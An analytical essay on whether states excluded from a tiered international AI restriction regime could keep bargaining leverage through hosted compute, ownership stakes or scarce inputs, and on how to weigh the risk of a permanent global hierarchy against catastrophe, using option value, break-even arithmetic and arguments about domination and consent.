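An agreement made in advance could help an excluded state if that state already holds something the leaders need. It then wouldn't have to rely on promises, which the leaders could break once they were strong enough.

A modest asset that lasts may be worth more than a strong one that is about to expire. In the example, if the weaker state's chance is about to fall to 0.05, it will accept a deal only if its position next period is worth at least 2.8, whatever the leader wants by then. An asset that secured 28% of the benefits permanently would be enough, but one that worked for only five periods would have to secure 68% while it lasted.

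Promises of access have already proved fragile. Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues (2026) report in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that Washington's June 2026 order came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the government's motive was domestic cybersecurity and that it hadn't seriously considered the effect on allies. Partners can therefore lose access even when nobody intends to exploit them.

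#### Computing power on its own soil

Forethought suggests that middle powers could threaten to shut down the leader's data centres on their territory. The threat works only if losing those data centres would matter to the leader. Few countries other than the United States and China host enough computing capacity for that, since those two host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. The leader could also delete its models remotely to keep them from the host, although the host would still have the chips and could run open-weight models on them.

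This leverage weakens as the leader builds more capacity at home and as the chips become outdated. It disappears if the leader can switch the chips off from abroad. War can also remove it. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes how Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026.

Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects to the whole exchange because she thinks Europe would be offering permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks to American companies while becoming more dependent on them. She is probably right about any deal that makes the host only a customer. A host that controlled the building and could legally use the chips itself if the supplier broke the contract would be in a better position.

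#### Ownership stakes

Forethought also suggests investing in the leading AI companies. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, shows that a small country can do this on a large scale. Unlike the other levers, a stake becomes more valuable as the leader pulls ahead.

However, shares provide income, not access to models or influence over a foreign government. They also remain under the leader's jurisdiction, so it could freeze an excluded state's shares, as Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. The more valuable the stake became, the more tempting this would be. A stake would be most reliable while the leader still needed foreign investors, which may not be for long if AI makes its companies extremely profitable.

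#### Control of scarce inputs

Chatham House advises middle powers to become indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain. The best example is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands stopped exporting the machines, existing AI systems would keep running, but chipmakers would struggle to expand. Without spare parts and servicing, their current machines would gradually become less reliable.

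In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht calls export controls on ASML's machines an "appealing desperation move" that may go against Dutch and European economic interests. The controls would hurt chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea before they hurt American data centres. Washington could also retaliate, since ASML makes light sources for its machines in California. American export rules already apply to some chip equipment made abroad, which limits Dutch control over the machines, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

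A supplier may also be able to use its leverage only once. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes supply-chain leverage as a possible "depreciating asset", because customers look for alternatives after a cut-off.

China's control of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, suggests that a supplier's leverage can weaken slowly. After China restricted supplies to Japan in 2010, Japan took around a decade to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to 60%. In 2025 China restricted exports again and won tariff cuts from the United States. But most excluded states have much less market power than China, and a leader with very capable AI might design substitutes for scarce parts faster than Japan found new suppliers.

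In *The Moonshot*, Leicht makes the more basic objection that no economic interdependence "truly binds this sort of administration" in Washington. The Greenland dispute suggests this is too strong. President Trump dropped his demand to own the island after European governments prepared trade counter-measures and financial markets reacted badly, according to Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*. But the same article finds more cases in which middle powers gave way or did nothing.

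### Which levers would matter in different futures

Winter-Levy and his colleagues describe the choices that middle powers face using two variables: the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", meaning the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. Together these produce four scenarios. The table matches each scenario's name to the combination it most naturally describes and adds the levers that would probably matter there.

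| Scenario | Frontier progress | Frontier premium | Most useful levers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Scarce inputs, until the leaders can replace them |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Scarce inputs and hosted data centres |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Computing power for running cheap models |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Little leverage needed; skills and wide use matter more |

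If the premium is small, an excluded state can get most of what it needs from cheap models, provided the treaty lets it use them. It may want to renegotiate, but it doesn't urgently need to. If the premium is large and progress is slow, the state needs access to the best systems, but its bargaining power lasts longer. It could sign a five-year contract and expect to still have something to offer when it expires.

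The critics are most worried about Chokepoint World, in which a few companies have systems that others can't copy and the United States restricts access. Winter-Levy and colleagues think leverage over the supply chain would be most valuable in that world. But fast progress could also help the leaders replace scarce inputs. If *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is right that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes, every other source of leverage would eventually lose its force. The leaders would then need a supplier's products and cooperation only for a limited time.

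The supplier could use that period to trade its leverage for something more lasting, such as copies of models that it could run in its own data centres, or enough chips to restart a programme. It could also deliver machines in stages, with each shipment depending on continued access to the models, so that neither side would have to trust a promise about the distant future. A treaty could protect this arrangement by letting suppliers suspend exports whenever a leader suspended access.

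A treaty meant to last might encourage suppliers to delay, which would harm them. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, a 1998 article by Fearon, argues that states have more reason to hold out for good terms when they expect to live with an agreement for a long time. Holding out may win a better deal in an ordinary negotiation, but here the leaders could stop needing a supplier that waited too long.

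Most states also couldn't gain leverage after signing. Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that Taiwan's position in semiconductors goes back to investments in the early 1980s. Bolivia has a great deal of lithium, but so do several other countries, and AI companies don't depend on it as they do on ASML's machines. Bolivia would need the Netherlands or South Korea to demand terms for all the excluded states, but either country could probably get a better deal by bargaining only for itself.

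## How to weigh a permanent hierarchy against a catastrophe

Even if critics are right that most excluded states could never reverse the leaders' advantage, a tiered regime might still be worth having, because it is meant to prevent disasters such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a superintelligent system. The worst of these disasters, human extinction, would also be irreversible, so the permanence of the hierarchy can't settle the moral question by itself.

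### What an open choice is worth

Economists have a precise reason for taking extra care with irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to open a virgin redwood forest to logging. The owner can always cut the forest down later but can't get it back once it's gone. If the owner expects to learn more about the forest's worth, keeping it has an additional value, now usually called option value. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

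Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the idea for two periods. Let A and B be the uncertain later benefits of preserving and developing the forest. Then

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where E means the average over everything that might happen. This is the gap between what an owner can expect by learning the facts before choosing and what the owner can expect by choosing on today's averages. It is never negative, because a better-informed owner can at worst make the same choice.

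Suppose an excluded state would gain treaty benefits worth 6 in the second period by closing its AI programme for good. The programme is equally likely to turn out to be worth 10 or nothing, an average of 5, so a government that ignored what it might learn would close it. A government that waited to find out would keep the programme if it proved valuable and sign the treaty if it didn't, for an average of 8. Waiting therefore adds 2, and the state should wait unless signing early brings more than 2 in the meantime. If late joiners got benefits worth only 2 instead of 6, waiting would gain nothing.

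Option value depends on learning, and the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the chance to gather new information as a condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is only partly true for AI. An excluded state can observe from outside whether the leading states' economies pull further ahead. But some facts about whether people can control very advanced systems may emerge only when somebody builds them, in which case people would learn less from a long halt than its supporters hope.

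The result is also limited to all-or-nothing choices. Economists have found that irreversibility doesn't always favour caution when the decision-maker can choose how far to go, as governments negotiating a treaty usually can.

### When both courses can close off the future

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has tried to turn option value into a rule for governments. He begins *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) by noting that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time doesn't run backwards. Permanence makes a serious harm worse, but a permanent loss can also hardly matter, as with losing a wisdom tooth.

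He then argues that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Cutting fossil fuel use may lead a country to build nuclear plants, which carry lasting risks of their own. A court that closes a logging road to protect a forest may prevent the removal of diseased trees and let the infection spread. He concludes that in such cases a government has to estimate how likely and how large the losses are on every side. His earlier *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) also recommends special precautions against worst-case scenarios, partly because people underestimate how much a small chance of catastrophic loss should count. This strengthens the case for a restriction, unless permanent tyranny is also one of the worst cases.

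Now suppose that waiting in the example adds a chance q of a catastrophe, which would inflict a loss of 100 on the state and wipe out its later benefits. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − q) − 100q, compared with 6 for signing. The two are equal when q is about 1.9%. If q is higher, the state should sign, even though doing so gives up a valuable option.

A single state's delay would rarely add that much risk. Bolivia's refusal to sign would add almost none, so Bolivia, considering only its own effect, should refuse. If every state with a serious AI programme reasoned the same way, the combined risk could be far above 1.9%. Each government can therefore have good reason to refuse on its own even though they would all do better to sign together.

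*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018), a later restatement, describes the precaution as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives. A tiered regime freezes only the excluded states and lets the leaders carry on. A temporary halt that bound everyone would fit the description much better, although it would delay useful products and leave today's inequalities in place.

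Officials might also find a tiered regime hard to undo even if they learned it was a mistake. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, about why American agencies must assess environmental effects before they commit to a project. Breyer thought administrators are much less willing to tear down something nearly finished than to stop something just begun. Companies and agencies that had come to depend on a licence would resist losing it, so a promise to review the regime in ten years is worth less than a careful review before it starts.

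### A break-even calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regime cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 0.5% and raises the chance of a permanent hierarchy from 10% to 40%. Let C be how bad the catastrophe would be and H how bad the hierarchy would be. The regime prevents an expected loss of 0.015 × C and causes one of 0.30 × H, so it is worthwhile only if C is at least 20 times H. More generally, the break-even ratio of C to H is the rise in the chance of hierarchy divided by the fall in the chance of catastrophe.

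| Change to the example | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of permanent hierarchy | Break-even ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% to 0.5% | 10% to 40% | 20 |
| Catastrophe is likelier | 10% to 2.5% | 10% to 40% | 4 |
| Catastrophe is less likely | 0.2% to 0.05% | 10% to 40% | 200 |
| The regime works less well | 2% to 1.5% | 10% to 40% | 60 |
| A hierarchy was likely anyway | 2% to 0.5% | 35% to 40% | 3.3 |
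| The regime makes a hierarchy less likely | 2% to 0.5% | 40% to 30% | Worthwhile at any ratio |

In the first three rows the regime removes three-quarters of the danger, yet the ratio ranges from 4 to 200. Two people who agree on how well a regime would work and how bad each outcome would be can still disagree about signing because their initial estimates of the danger differ. The table leaves out ordinary drawbacks, such as slower medical research, and including them would raise every ratio.

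The tiered regime also has to be better than the alternatives. Suppose a ceiling on everyone would cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.8% and raise the chance of a permanent hierarchy only to 15%. The ceiling is then better than doing nothing if a catastrophe is at least about 4 times as bad as a hierarchy. Replacing the ceiling with the tiered regime would lower the chance of catastrophe by another 0.3 percentage points but raise the chance of hierarchy by 25, which is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is at least 83 times as bad. Somebody who puts the ratio at 20 or 50 should prefer the ceiling, if the great powers would accept one.

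### Whether extinction is twenty times as bad

Whether extinction would be 20 times as bad as the hierarchy depends on how much people lose under the hierarchy and for how long. Suppose 80% of people live in excluded states and lose a share f of what makes their lives worth living. Extinction takes everything from everyone, so it is 1/(0.8 × f) times as bad. That equals 20 when f is 6.25%. The loss might be smaller than that in Leicht's periphery, which keeps growing but loses its influence, but it would be far larger under an unshakable police state.

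This assumes both losses last equally long. If humanity would otherwise survive for 10,000 years and the hierarchy lasted only 1,000, f would have to reach 62.5% before the restriction regime stopped being worthwhile. A hierarchy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending each year would last about 1,000 years on average. Permanence therefore matters a great deal to the critics' case, because it removes most of the advantage that subordination has over extinction. If AI could keep the hierarchy in place indefinitely, the threshold would return to about 6%.

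The answer also depends on whether people who are never born lose anything. On the view that they don't, extinction harms only the people alive at the time, while a permanent hierarchy harms every later generation. Over 10,000 years, or roughly 330 generations, the break-even value of f falls to about one part in 5,000. The weakness of this view is that it includes what later people lose under the hierarchy but not what they gain by existing.

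Many catastrophes would not cause extinction. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be horrifying, but the survivors could rebuild, and a hierarchy that lasted for thousands of years might well be worse. The case for accepting a high risk of permanent hierarchy therefore rests mostly on the most extreme dangers, which are also the hardest to estimate.

During the Cold War, people argued over a similar comparison, whether it was better to be "red or dead". The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) observes that policies changed the chances of Soviet domination and nuclear war, and that no policy choice was simply a choice between the two. Sidney Hook (1962), an American philosopher who opposed unilateral disarmament, warned that the West could end up "both Red and Dead". Excluded states might likewise accept a subordinate position under a tiered regime, and their people might still die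 in a disaster that the leading states caused, especially if those states kept racing each other.

Hook also feared that Soviet domination would be permanent. He argued that a communist government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could order a region to hand over its entire resistance movement or be destroyed. The Soviet Union dissolved 29 years after he wrote, but it never had such a monopoly, so his prediction remains untested.

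### Power that nobody can check

Adding up losses may miss what is wrong with a hierarchy. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers often treat slavery as the most obvious case, since the slaver has almost complete control over the enslaved person's actions. A kind slaver who lets people do as they like still dominates them, because they depend on his kindness.

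Pettit applies the same idea to relations between peoples. The leading states might give everyone else generous access to AI, share the profits and never make a threat. On his account, they would still wrong the excluded peoples if they could end this arrangement whenever they liked. This gives a reason to count even a benign hierarchy as a loss from the first day, although H in the break-even calculation might otherwise be close to zero.

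It is less clear how much AI would add to existing domination. The United States could already destroy Bolivia, but its nuclear weapons are of little use for running Bolivia's affairs. A foreign state or company that controlled the AI systems running a country's hospitals, banks and government offices could interfere in far more of that country's choices.

Someone who raises this objection can still accept that enough safety could justify a hierarchy. Pettit treats freedom from domination as a goal that institutions should promote, so they can accept some domination to prevent more. Sunstein connects irreversibility to option value, but he also thinks people who call a loss irreversible often mean that it has no real substitute. Higher incomes couldn't make up for a country's loss of self-government, just as money couldn't replace an extinct species. But he adds that a thing can be irreplaceable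 without being infinitely valuable, and people do trade such things away.

If the wrong is unchecked power, checks on that power are at least part of the remedy. An excluded state would be less dominated if it hosted essential data centres or had a secure vote in a joint project than if it received the same services as a gift.

### Consent on behalf of people not yet born

A government can agree to subordination for itself, but it is much harder to see how it could agree on behalf of its citizens' great-grandchildren. Governments often bind later generations through borders, debts and constitutions. Sunstein uses constitutions to show that giving up flexibility can be valuable, since a society may want to protect itself from its own future short-sightedness or from powerful interest groups. A treaty against dangerous AI could work the same way. However, later citizens can usually amend a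 constitution or renegotiate a debt. If the critics are right, later citizens of an excluded state could change nothing, so staying in the treaty wouldn't show that they agreed to it.

Another argument for leaving problems to later generations is that they will probably be richer and know more. Sunstein takes this argument seriously for climate change, where money can repair some of the damage. It works badly for a permanent hierarchy, because the descendants of an excluded people could be much richer than their ancestors and still have less power relative to the leaders.

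Supporters of a restriction can reply that refusing one also binds later generations, and that extinction would leave none to consent. Excluded peoples gain from survival as much as anyone. In the original example, the restriction raises an excluded citizen's risk of living under the hierarchy by 30 points and lowers their risk of death by 1.5 points. That citizen could reasonably accept if the hierarchy would take away less than 5% of what makes life worth living. This threshold is slightly stricter than the 6.25% for the world as a whole, because people in the leading states lose nothing from the hierarchy. Sunstein similarly warns that the burden of a precaution may fall on those least able to bear it.

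This reply shows that an excluded people could rationally sign, but not that the terms would be fair. Almost any terms are better than extinction, so the leaders could take nearly everything and still point to the other side's consent. An English court dealt with this problem in a 1903 case in which a tug's master told the captain of a ship in danger that a tow would cost £1,000 "or no rope". The captain agreed, but the court set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200. It accepted that the captain had wanted to be rescued but refused to treat the price as freely agreed.

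The leading states would have a weak claim to a permanent lead, since their own frontier projects would be a large part of the danger. An excluded state could therefore accept the restriction and still reject a permanent hierarchy. It might ask for a fixed term, so that each generation could decide again whether to consent. But every renewal would give governments a chance to restart the race, and a resulting catastrophe would take the decision away from all later generations.
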